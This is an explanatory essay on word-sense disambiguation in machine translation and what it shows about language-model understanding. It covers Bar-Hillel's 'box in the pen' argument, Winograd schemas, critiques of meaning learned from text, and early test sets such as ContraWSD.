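# Word-sense disambiguation in translation as a test of language-model understanding

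## What it means to choose a translation by a word's sense

Word-sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of working out which meaning of a word a writer intends in a given context. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) traces it back to Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum on machine translation. Translators can't avoid the task, because two languages rarely divide meanings among words in the same way. *DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous words, includes the example "He poured a shot of whiskey". A German translator can write *Gläschen* (little glass) or *Schlückchen* (little sip) for "shot", but not *Schlag* (a blow) or *Injektion*. In Italian, *bicchierino* and *goccio* are right, while *sparo* (a gunshot) and *iniezione* are wrong. In Spanish, the right words are *chupito* and *trago*, not *tiro* and *inyección*.

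Each of the wrong words is a correct translation of "shot" in some other sentence. A system that writes *Injektion* here has used a German noun that any dictionary lists under "shot", and the sentence may be fluent. This is a disambiguation error, a translation that expresses a real sense of the source word but not the one meant in that context. Writing *Flasche* (bottle) would be a different kind of mistake, because "shot" never means a bottle.

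### Senses and lists of senses

A word sense is one of the distinct meanings a word can carry. Navigli says "shot" has many senses and gives five: an injection, an attempt at a basket, a small drink, the flight of an arrow, and a range, as in a cottage "within shot of" a lighthouse. Linguists often separate homonymy, where the meanings are unrelated (the bank that lends money and the bank of a river), from polysemy, where they are related (the bank as a company and the bank as the building on the corner), but the textbook chapter *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses "polysemy" for both. In either case, a translator needs to know whether the other language has one word for the two meanings or a separate word for each.

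Deciding whether two uses of a word are two senses takes some judgement. One test joins both uses in a single sentence and checks whether the result sounds odd. A flight can serve breakfast and an airline can serve Philadelphia, but "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds odd, which suggests that "serve" has two senses. Researchers mostly skip this work and use an existing sense inventory, which is a fixed list of senses. For English the usual one is WordNet, a database that groups near-synonyms into sets, each standing for one concept. BabelNet applies the same model to many languages, so a single entry for the bird contains "duck", *Ente*, *anatra* and *pato*. An inventory can also be much cruder. For translation into Spanish, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the senses listed for "bass" might simply be its Spanish translations, such as *lubina* for the fish and *bajo*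 for the instrument.

The finer sense inventories make some distinctions that people can't apply consistently. WordNet gives the noun "bass" eight senses, with separate entries for the flesh of the sea fish, the flesh of the freshwater fish, and the fish themselves. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three professional lexicographers label a set of hard cases with WordNet senses. The lexicographers' agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Merging the fine senses into broader ones raised it. So when a system "misses" a WordNet sense, it may only have chosen a sense that some lexicographers would also choose. Translation partly avoids this problem because speakers of the target language already use different words for some senses. Spanish speakers, for example, don't need a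 lexicographer to know that *bajo*, the word for a musical bass, is wrong for a fish.

### When a translation shows which sense the system chose

Whether a translation reveals the sense a system chose depends on whether the target language has a different word for each sense. French has *banque* for the financial bank and *rive* for the river's edge, and Spanish has *murciélago* for the animal and *bate* for the baseball bat. A system translating the English word has to choose between them, and anyone who knows both languages can see which sense it chose.

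Sometimes a word in the target language has the same ambiguity as the source word. German *Stelle* can mean a job or a place, and English "position" can translate either sense. German *Maus* and French *souris*, like English "mouse", cover both the rodent and the computer device. A correct translation of such a word is no evidence that the system resolved its sense. Martelli and colleagues report that Rios, Müller and Sennrich removed *Stelle* from their early German–English test set for this reason.

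Sometimes a source word has a single sense that the target language divides more finely. A translator must choose between *Wand* (an indoor wall) and *Mauer* (an outdoor wall) in German, and between *gege* (older brother) and *didi* (younger brother) in Mandarin, though English speakers don't feel that "wall" or "brother" is ambiguous. Spanish also has two words for walls, as in the title of Chaudhary, Yin and colleagues' *When is Wall a Pared and when a Muro?* (2021). They call the general task lexical selection, which means picking the translation of a word that fits a given source sentence from a set of possible translations. In Farsi, for example, dates (the fruit) are called *khorma*, *rotab* or *kharak* depending on their ripeness and dryness. In "she brings me dried dates and tells me old stories", the word "dried" points to *khorma*. Without it, the English sentence would still be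 clear, but the translator wouldn't know which Farsi word to use.

In *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation*, Barua, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) showed native speakers of nine languages English sentences containing a word with several possible translations, and asked them to choose among the candidates. Three people judged each language. A majority chose the word used in the original translation for 59% of the sentences in Farsi and 81% in Latvian, with the other languages in between. In the remaining sentences, either the English did not carry the information needed to choose, or more than one word would have served. That is a large share of ordinary text, and we can learn little about a system from a "wrong" choice in such sentences.

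One English word can be in several of these situations at once. "Leg" becomes *étape* in French for the leg of a journey, *pied* for a chair's, *patte* for an animal's and *jambe* for a person's. The leg of a journey is plainly a separate sense. Whether an animal's leg and a person's leg are two senses or one sense that French subdivides depends on the sense inventory, and I doubt the answer matters much.

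### How a system arrives at a target word

Neural translation systems learn from large numbers of sentence pairs, and most have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the source sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector depends on the whole sentence, so "shot" gets different numbers next to "whiskey" than next to "nurse". Older methods gave each word one vector for all its senses. The decoder then writes the translation from left to right. At each step it draws on the source vectors, weighting some more than others, and assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the source sentence and what it has written so far. A search procedure, most commonly beam search, turns these probabilities into a sentence. Beam search keeps several partial translations at once, usually between five and ten according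 to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Machine Translation*, and ranks them by the summed log probabilities of their pieces.

The system never uses a list of senses. If it disambiguates "shot", it does so somewhere in the vectors and probabilities, and the only visible result is that it ranks *Gläschen* above *Injektion*.

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, most of which is not translation. It usually has no separate encoder, and it translates by continuing, one piece at a time, a text that starts with the instruction and the source sentence. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that LLMs translate largely by reading the source into a space of features that many languages share, then writing the target sentence from those features. In one experiment, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama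 model extra training on Xhosa. Training on unpaired text, four fifths of it Xhosa, raised the model's score for translating Xhosa into English from 16.8 to 24.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Training on paired Xhosa and English sentences raised it to 24.9. For a smaller model, unpaired text produced 73% of the gain from paired text. The experiments covered only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers expect that mechanisms specific to translation exist alongside the shared features. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found that one small set of components inside LLMs handles which language to write in, and a different small set handles preserving the meaning.

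LLMs now dominate machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 36 entries, most of which used them. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Sol, when it reasoned this way, averaged 92 out of 100 on general translation, against 71 for Microsoft Translator, as scored by other AI models. Some systems produce several translations and choose among them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an LLM writes a pool of candidates and LLM judges compare them in pairs and vote. Such a system could draft *Injektion* and then reject it, so it may settle on a word's sense well after the first draft.

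### The odds against a rare sense

Whatever the machinery, the choice has a simple logical shape. Suppose that "pen" means the writing tool 95% of the time and an enclosure for children or animals 5% of the time. (The figures are invented, and a farming newsletter would have very different ones.) Before looking at the context, the odds are 19 to 1 for the writing tool. Bayes' rule says how the context should change them:

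P(enclosure | context) / P(writing tool | context) = [P(context | enclosure) / P(context | writing tool)] × [0.05 / 0.95]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this context is if the writer means an enclosure. The second factor is 1/19, so the enclosure is the more probable sense only if the likelihood ratio is above 19. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence, but it raises the probability of the enclosure only from 5% to 34%. A ratio of 100 raises it to 84%.

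"The box was in the pen", a version of Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's famous example, shows where such a ratio comes from. Boxes fit into playpens and don't usually fit into fountain pens, so the ratio might be 200, which is enough to overcome the prior odds and make the playpen about ten times as likely as the writing tool. But Translation Research Group's *Ambiguity* (2001) describes a spy story about ultra-miniature boxes of secret information, in which "pen" in the same sentence would mean the writing tool. Boxes that small could fit into a fountain pen, so the ratio might fall to 2, which would make the writing tool more likely again, by 9.5 to 1. Bayes' rule combines the ratio with the prior odds, but estimating the ratio takes knowledge of pens, boxes and the story so far.

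A preference for common senses is therefore not in itself a fault. With a ratio of 10, an ideal reasoner who must commit to one French word writes *stylo* (writing pen) every time. It is wrong in about a third of such cases, all of them cases where the writer meant the enclosure, so it would score zero on a test of rare senses alone. A mistake on a rare sense should count against a system only if the context settles the sense. Martelli and colleagues instructed their annotators to check that each sentence fixed the meaning of the ambiguous word unequivocally. Disambiguation bias is the tendency to translate a word by a more common sense when the writer means a rarer one. The word "bias" is fair when the context settles the sense and the system still chooses the more common one.

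The two-sense calculation leaves out the fact that translation systems rank words and sentences, not senses. If a system translating *pen* gives *stylo* 45%, *parc* (playpen) 30% and *enclos* (animal pen) 25%, the enclosure sense has 55% in total, but a procedure that picks the single most likely word writes *stylo*. A sense with several good translations can therefore lose to one with a single obvious translation, even when the system has weighed the context correctly.

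### A working criterion for tracking meaning

Plain accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to whether a program chooses translations by a word's sense. In the example, a program that always wrote *stylo* would be right 95% of the time without looking at any neighbouring words. A standard baseline in WSD is to always choose a word's most frequent sense, as counted in a reference collection of texts. Jurafsky and Martin call this baseline surprisingly strong.

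A better criterion is that a system tracks meaning to the extent that its translation changes with evidence about the word's sense and stays the same when irrelevant words change. If "He poured a shot of whiskey" becomes "The nurse gave him a shot", the German word for "shot" should change. If "he" in the first sentence becomes "the sergeant", the German word should stay the same, even though "sergeant" often appears near gunshots in text. "Sergeant" is then a surface cue, meaning a word that usually accompanies a sense, whether or not it bears on the meaning of this sentence. Both conditions are necessary, because the program that always writes *stylo* meets only the second, and a program that reacts to every nearby word meets only the first.

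Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the rest of the sentence. In a short, vague sentence, "sergeant" would be legitimate evidence that "shot" means a gunshot, and a Bayesian reader would use it, but if whiskey is being poured it should make almost no difference. The error is giving a cue more weight than it deserves in that sentence, which is a matter of degree, and so is tracking meaning. The translation also may not show that the system responded to evidence. If evidence raises the probability of the enclosure sense of "pen" from 5% to 34%, the system still writes *stylo*, and only someone who inspects the probabilities would see the change. The criterion can't be applied where the target language keeps the ambiguity, because the same word translates both senses.

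This behavioural test applies in the same way to an encoder-decoder system, an LLM and a human translator. It does not show whether any of them has experiences or intends anything by the words it writes.

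## The argument that translation needs knowledge of the world

### Weaver's window

Before any program could translate a paragraph, researchers disagreed about whether the words around an ambiguous word are enough to settle its sense. *Translation* (Weaver, 1949) argued that they are. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent this memorandum to about two hundred acquaintances, and it prompted much of the early work on machine translation. He imagined someone reading a book through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. The reader sees "fast" and can't tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole is widened to show enough words on either side, the reader can decide. Weaver reasoned that the middle word of a book is unambiguous to someone who has read the whole book, provided the author writes well enough to communicate at all.

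Weaver asked how small N could be and still give the right sense in a tolerable share of cases. He expected the answer to vary with the subject, perhaps from zero for an article on a known mathematical topic to a larger number for sociology. He thought it might also vary from word to word, and he wondered whether the nearest nouns would help more than the nearest words of every kind. He ruled out a dictionary that lists every phrase of 2N + 1 words. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, a figure he mentions elsewhere in the memorandum, and N set to 2, there are 2,000⁵ possible five-word strings, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶. A program would therefore need a way to handle windows that had not been listed in advance, and Weaver did not specify one.

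### Bar-Hillel's toy box

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first people to work on machine translation, thought that Weaver had made a simple mistake. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he accepted that a long enough passage settles the sense of a word for an intelligent reader, since authors write for such readers, but argued that the same passage might not settle it for a computer.

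In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen," and ends with John very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play.

1. Anyone who knows English well takes "pen" in this story to mean the playpen, and does so without hesitating.
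2. The target language almost certainly has different words for the two things, so a translator has to choose.
3. Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. The other aids that researchers had proposed, such as grammar and neighbouring words, don't settle the matter.
4. Computers don't have this knowledge, and no existing dictionary or program gives it to them.
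5. Giving it to them would take a "universal encyclopedia", and even that would not be enough, because people know endlessly many facts that they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, and works this out when needed. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.
6. Sentences of this kind turn up at least sometimes in the texts that people want translated.

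Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine translation service could not match a qualified human translator unless a human editor corrected its output. He used "fully automatic high quality translation" to mean translation that meets this standard without an editor.

Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the choice. His demonstration is an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which calls the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". But in discussing the chairs, he allowed that one could envisage a machine making the same inferences. If the other premises hold, his argument establishes only the weaker conclusion that nobody in 1960 knew how to build such a machine.

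The sixth premise is also weaker than he needed. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. His standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, so a machine that occasionally mistranslated a word like "pen" could still meet it by making fewer mistakes elsewhere.

A brief example in the same paper is a stronger objection to the methods of the time. The pen is a writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand" and an enclosure in "The inkstand was in the pen", but the two sentences contain exactly the same words. Any method that uses only the nearby words and ignores their order must translate "pen" the same way in both, so it gets at least one of them wrong no matter how many nearby words it uses.

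Bar-Hillel also foresaw the problem of disambiguation bias. Some groups proposed that when a program couldn't resolve a word, it should print the most frequent translation. He thought this dangerous because the result would be smooth, grammatical text with few cues to warn the reader of errors. He preferred a machine that listed the alternatives for an editor.

### Needing the knowledge and being able to have it

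Bar-Hillel's argument combines the claim that choosing the right word for "pen" requires knowledge of the sizes of things with the claim that a machine can't have that knowledge. A reader may accept either claim and reject the other.

The story of Little John is a poor test of whether choosing the right sense of "pen" requires knowledge of sizes. The words "little" and "toy" appear in text about children, and so do playpens. A program that only counted which words occur together could therefore choose the playpen without any information about size. In the odds calculation for "pen", those two words might supply most of the likelihood ratio. Removing them, or putting a child's toy box next to a writing pen, would make the test harder.

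If a program correctly translates many new sentences of this kind, including reversed ones like the inkstand pair, then at least one of the two claims is false. Either the program has the knowledge in some form, or the choice didn't require it. We can't tell which from the translations alone, and much of the later dispute is about this question. Failures are no easier to interpret, because a system may have the relevant information but not use it when translating.

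### Replies from Cambridge and Stanford

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, published her reply before Bar-Hillel's article came out, because she was answering a version he had circulated in February 1959. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959), she denied that English speakers understand the pen sentence at all when they hear it. She also pointed out that "the box is in the pen" reverses a common sentence, "the pen is in the box". She had looked for a similar reversal in real texts and couldn't find one. She argued that a fair counterexample must come from an actual text, with at least a page of the surrounding matter, and that people must be able to translate it. She thought critics forgot how often human translators also get stuck, and invited them to try translating "he shot the wrong woman" into French.

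She argued that writers prepare their readers for an unusual use of a word. To show this, she wrote a page in the voice of a pompous child psychiatrist. In it, a mother puts John's box into his play-pen, and John fills the pen with cushions, books and an inkstand. A machine could list the most frequent words and phrases on the page, find "play-pen" and "in the pen" among them, use a thesaurus to work out the phrase once, and translate it the same way every time. She recommended turning the machine "not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist".

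Masterman's reply works well against the claim that translators will often need knowledge of sizes, but less well against Bar-Hillel's example. Her story includes the word "play-pen", whereas his readers had to infer that meaning. Her rule also fails if John drops his pen in the pen. Her case would be stronger if a survey of real texts showed that repeated or explicit wording nearly always makes the sense of an ambiguous word clear, and weaker if the survey regularly found passages that leave the sense to the reader's knowledge. Neither she nor Bar-Hillel had such a survey.

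Yorick Wilks, working at Stanford, tried to find out how little knowledge a translation program could manage with. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Machine Translation* (Wilks, 1972) described a system for translating English paragraphs into French with a vocabulary of a few hundred words. Its dictionary recorded simple facts about each sense, for example that a soldier is a human being or that a hand is part of a body. The program matched stretches of text against a stock of basic message patterns and, if several readings were possible, kept the one with the most connections between its parts. Wilks later called this approach preference semantics. In "The policeman interrogated the crook", "interrogate" prefers a human object, so reading "crook" as a criminal gives one more connection than reading it as a shepherd's staff. A sentence that violates a preference still gets a reading,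 which is useful for metaphors.

Wilks thought that anyone who believed translation required knowledge of the world in some strong sense ought to prove it. He noted that a program can translate "is" into French without deciding whether a logician would call it identity or class membership. If he is right, errors should mostly disappear once a system has dictionary-like facts such as "soldiers are human", before anyone adds facts about sizes, motives or local politics. A vocabulary of a few hundred words was too small to test this.

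### What large text collections contain

Other researchers accepted that translation needs knowledge of the world and tried to supply it. In the 1980s some groups built translation systems around large stores of facts, compiled by hand or automatically, which were roughly the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Statistical methods then displaced these systems. In his lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), Kyunghyun Cho returns to Weaver's memorandum and observes that a neural translation system needs a large collection of translated sentences and almost no linguistic knowledge from its builders. His observation concerns knowledge of grammar and vocabulary. The stronger statistical reply to Bar-Hillel is that large text collections also contain traces of what people know about the world.

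Language models could plausibly learn the relative sizes of objects from text. People rarely write that a playpen is bigger than a toy box, but they write about putting toys into playpens and pens into boxes, and almost never about putting boxes into fountain pens. This pattern reflects the sizes of the objects. A program that learns the pattern predicts text better, and it may be able to apply the pattern to containers and contents it has not seen together.

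Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation: Early Criticisms Revisited*, give this a philosophical basis. They adopt the later Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in how people use it, and argue that statistical systems and LLMs approximate meaning because they record regularities of use. In their example, the word "football" nearby leads a system to translate "duck" in "He saw her duck" as lowering oneself rather than the bird. The example is invented, though, and would fit Masterman's sociologist or a mere surface cue equally well.

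*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence, though its tests date from about 2020. It takes its title from Bar-Hillel but doesn't test his sentence. Linguists and translators wrote 1,200 items for Chinese-to-English translation, each with a correct and an incorrect English version. In one, the Chinese word *gongguan* can mean an attack or a concentrated research effort, and the wrong translation has the main force launching "a research on the enemy's building". For 94% of the items, the English versions alone are enough to tell which is right. The researchers could therefore give both versions, without the Chinese, to language models that had learned only from text, and check which one each model scored higher. On the items about ambiguous words, five such models chose correctly between 78% and 82% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Across all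 the items, including those with ambiguous grammar, the best model reached 71%, while translation systems reached at most 60%.

These results support the idea that text alone supplies some of what Bar-Hillel thought a machine would lack. I would not claim more than that, because "launched an attack" is also a much more common phrase than "launched a research", and a model can choose it without knowing anything about armies or buildings. The translation systems' lower scores suggest that their training on sentence pairs gave them less of this information, or that they made less use of it. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, found that adding knowledge from pretraining helps, which fits either explanation. The statistical reply would fully succeed only if a text-trained system kept choosing correctly when common phrases pointed to the wrong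 sense.

### Pronouns that depend on the facts

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, who was building a program that could converse about toy blocks, devised an example that works like the pen sentence but has no ambiguous noun. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", where "they" refers to the councilmen. If the ending is changed to "because they advocated revolution", "they" refers to the women. French has a masculine and a feminine "they", so a translator must write *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women. The grammar of the English sentence doesn't determine which is correct, so the translator has to know something about what councils worry about and why they refuse permits.

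Wilks objected to a version in which the second sentence ends "because they were communists", arguing that the answer depends on whether the council is "Washington's or Peking's". An intelligent system might be right to refuse to resolve such trick examples. His objection is fair for that wording, which relies on what an average American of the time would assume, but it is weaker against examples that depend on physical facts.

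In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such examples, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or because "it" is too small. Changing that one word changes what the pronoun refers to, so a program that always chooses the noun that is more likely in general gets one version wrong. Levesque also wanted items that nobody could solve by looking up which words usually occur together. The test is in English, but a French translation shows which noun "it" was taken to mean, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. The correct translation uses *il* when "it" is too big and *elle* when "it" is too small. As in Bar-Hillel's story, the reader needs to know about containers and sizes to choose correctly.

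The test remained unsolved for less than a decade. By 2019, several systems based on large text-trained models, with further training on similar problems, scored above 90%, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). If choosing the referent needs knowledge of the world, these systems had either some of that knowledge or a substitute that worked well enough. The extra training makes a substitute more plausible.

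Systems that chose correctly in English could still get the French pronoun wrong. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had helped to develop Levesque's test, kept a list of easy sentences that translation systems get wrong. In the March 2023 edition, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, all the systems he tried translated "they" in "The doctor and her sister shouted to Jacques, but they weren't loud enough" as the masculine *ils*, although both people are women. When he replaced the doctor with a secretary, three of them switched to the feminine *elles*. The occupation should make no difference, so those three were following a stereotype about who does which job. In another sentence, Henry sits between Marie and the stage at the theatre, so her view is blocked. French *sa vue* can mean "his view" or "her view", and all five systems that Davis could test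 wrote "his".

### The pen sentence on recent systems

Few people have tested machine translation on Bar-Hillel's own passage. Michael Farrell, a translator who teaches at IULM University in Milan, reported an informal trial in *You, human* (2024). He asked GPT-4, Google Translate and DeepL to translate the story about Little John into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. There seems to be no published trial of the passage on systems from 2025 or 2026.

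Farrell denied that Google Translate and DeepL had acquired any awareness of dimensions. He argued that the passage is ambiguous even for people, since John might live on a farm and have found his box among the sheep. That ambiguity concerns which enclosure Bar-Hillel meant. It doesn't explain how the two systems avoided the word for a writing tool, which was the choice Bar-Hillel said no program could make. Still, one passage shows very little, and scholars have quoted this one and explained the answer for more than sixty years, so any system with a large training collection has probably been trained on it. A correct answer today may come from those explanations. GPT-4's wrong answer is more informative, because the system probably had the explanation available and still wrote *penna*.

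Davis has a less famous sentence that works better as a test of word sense: "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French uses *travailler* for a person working and *fonctionner* for a clock working. Google Translate, DeepL and Bing's chatbot chose the right sense, while Systran, Bing Translator and ChatGPT produced translations in which the mechanic had stopped functioning. Davis then made both the mechanic and the clocks plural, and Google Translate went wrong. When he changed the sentence so that several mechanics came to fix "the clock and the dishwasher", DeepL went wrong too, and only Bing's chatbot was still right. None of these changes alters what mechanics do. A system that knew the relevant fact and used it should not have been affected by them, so at least some of the earlier correct answers depended on something less reliable than that knowledge. Davis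 warned that his list was not a benchmark, because he chose sentences that systems had failed on, and all of these systems are now old.

Farrell's other example concerns a film. Italian distributors released *Monty Python's Life of Brian* as *Brian di Nazareth*, and GPT-4 did not translate the Italian title back into the original English one. He took this to show that machines have only the text around a word, while people also have the situation and culture around the text, and that if Bar-Hillel was right about inference, "no LLM will ever be large enough". But reference works print the film's Italian title, so a system could learn it from text, and failure to do so in 2024 shows little about inference.

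### Whether text alone can yield meaning

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who has translated poetry and novels, renewed Bar-Hillel's complaint in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an article in *The Atlantic*. He gave Google's neural system a short passage about a couple who own everything in pairs, including "his car and her car". The system translated this phrase as *sa voiture et sa voiture*. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the translation lost the distinction between his car and hers. A person who had pictured the household would have noticed the problem and added *à lui* and *à elle*. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without any idea that words stand for things. He agreed with Bar-Hillel that good translation needs understanding, but he did not rule out that a machine could have it.

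Errors like the one with the cars support his diagnosis of the 2018 system. If later systems correctly translate new passages of the same kind, though, he must either accept that they have acquired some understanding or give up the claim that this sort of translation requires it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning. They used "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and "meaning" for the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Such a system, they argued, cannot learn this relation because it encounters only the language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A very clever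 octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk well. But when the other islander is facing a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, it cannot give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything outside language.

As a claim about what "meaning" is, this is hard to test with translations, because a perfect translator that learned only from text would still lack meaning by their definition. The octopus story adds a testable prediction about behaviour, that such a system will fail in new situations that its patterns don't cover. It would be evidence against this prediction if a text-only system reliably chose the right word for "pen" in unfamiliar scenes with no helpful neighbouring words, and evidence for it if the system defaulted to the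 more common sense.

The system's training data matters here. A collection of translated sentences is all form, but people who knew about boxes and playpens made the translations, so a system trained on it can copy the results of their knowledge. LLMs get much less of this help. In *Translation in the Wild*, Balashov (2025) asks why they translate so well when their training has no translation objective. The Xhosa experiment by Brinton and colleagues makes this even more puzzling, because unpaired text improved translation almost as much as paired text. But many current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so Bender and Koller's argument, which is about training on form alone, doesn't straightforwardly apply to them, regardless of what they translate correctly.

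Some researchers have replied that learning from text misses less than Bender and Koller supposed. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. On this view, knowing that playpens hold toys and toddlers is a large part of knowing what "playpen" means. Translation results are fairly direct evidence for this view if a model's choices are consistent across many sentences about playpens, boxes and toys, and against it if the model chooses well in one sentence and contradicts itself in the next.

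William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) treated part of the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that can find out from text whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression keeps one value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent without learning what they refer to. If values may change with context, there are languages for which no procedure can do this. Ambiguous words are a familiar case of values that change with context, but the result doesn't show that their senses can't be learned from text. It applies only to some possible languages, and English may not be one of them. A translator also needs to be right only about the contexts that people actually write.

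Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate the meaning of words from the state of the system that produces them. Sceptics often argue that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have none. Several defenders of chatbots respond by revising the theory of meaning. Stone and Stojnić think no revision is necessary, because the social conventions that give a sentence its meaning already apply to a chatbot's output. They add that calling an answer false, or a quotation fabricated, assumes that its words have their ordinary meaning.

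The same holds for translation. *Injektion* is the wrong word for a drink of whiskey because of what German speakers mean by it, and it would be wrong whether it was chosen by a person, by an LLM or at random. Stone and Stojnić's view is therefore compatible with any translation score. It also does not support inferring from a correct *Gläschen* that the system understood the sentence.

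## The first test sets for neural translation systems

Bar-Hillel and Masterman argued over a few sentences, most of them invented. Between 2010 and 2019, researchers collected thousands of sentences from real texts and counted how often programs chose the right sense. These test sets and the systems they measured are now obsolete, but later tests used the same methods and had some of the same problems.

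### Supplying a single word

SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams test their programs on a shared language task, included cross-lingual WSD in 2010 and 2013. *SemEval-2010 Task 3* (Lefever and Hoste, 2010) describes the first edition, in which programs had to translate only the focus word, one of 20 English nouns. The organisers took the senses of each noun from translations in the proceedings of the European Parliament. The senses they found for "coach" were a sports manager, a bus, a carriage and part of a train.

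Annotators chose up to three good translations of one word in each sentence, and a program scored higher for a word that more annotators had chosen. For a sentence about the national coach of the Irish teams, all three Dutch annotators chose *coach* and *trainer*, and two other words got one vote each. A program that answered *trainer* received three of the eight votes, or 37.5%, even though every annotator had chosen that word.

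The low scores therefore don't mean that programs usually chose the wrong sense. In 2010 the best Spanish entry averaged 23%, against 18% for always giving the most frequent translation. *SemEval-2013 Task 10* (Lefever and Hoste, 2013) reports that the figures for 2013 were 32% and 23%. It also mentions that Google Translate had translated *avocat* as "lawyer" in a French sentence about eating avocado.

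### ContraWSD and forced choice

A test that expects particular words penalises good synonyms. To avoid this, Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich (2017), in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings*, used the fact that a neural translation system can assign a probability to any target sentence, including one it would never write. They built ContraWSD, a forced-choice test, in four steps:

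1. They listed German nouns with clearly different translations and grouped the translations that can replace one another. *Schlange* has "snake" and "serpent" in one group, and "line" and "queue" in the other.
2. They took German sentences containing these nouns from existing translated texts, each with its human translation, called the reference.
3. A program made copies of the reference, replacing the noun's translation with a word from another group.
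4. A system passed an item only if it gave the reference a higher score than every copy.

In one item, a traveller with an American passport writes "stellte mich in die Schlange für Extranjeros". The reference has "got in the line for Extranjeros", and the two copies have "snake" and "serpent" instead of "line". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. All three versions are identical up to "got in the", so that part cancels out. With invented probabilities, the rest might look like this:

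| Version | Probability of the noun | Probability of "for Extranjeros" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| line (reference) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0060 |
| snake | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0040 |
| serpent | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The reference has the highest product, so this system passes. It would fail if either copy scored higher.

Rios and colleagues left out words whose grammar reveals the sense. *Leiter*, for example, means a leader when masculine and a ladder when feminine. They also included up to 100 sentences for each sense, which made rare senses far more common in the test set than in ordinary text, so a program that always chose the most frequent sense would do no better than guessing.

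The test has 7,243 German–English items and 6,746 German–French ones, with an average of 3.5 and 2.2 altered copies per item. The baseline systems, each trained on 2.1 million sentence pairs, passed 71% and 70%. One person per language pair tried a sample of 100 to 150 items without the surrounding text and got about 96% and 93% right. The sentence alone is therefore usually enough to determine the sense, but in "Sehen Sie die Muster?", for example, "Muster" could mean patterns or examples.

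Accuracy depended heavily on how often the sense had occurred in the training data. These are some of the frequency bands that Rios and colleagues report:

| Occurrences of the sense in training | German–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 86% | 93% |
| 201 to 500 | 78% | 84% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% | 52% |
| 0 to 20 | 31% | 49% |

The decline is uneven, partly because some frequency bands contain only a few senses. Measuring accuracy by frequency also can't distinguish between two possible causes of the decline. A system may detect the evidence for a rare sense but give too much weight to the common one, or it may have seen too few examples to learn what the evidence looks like.

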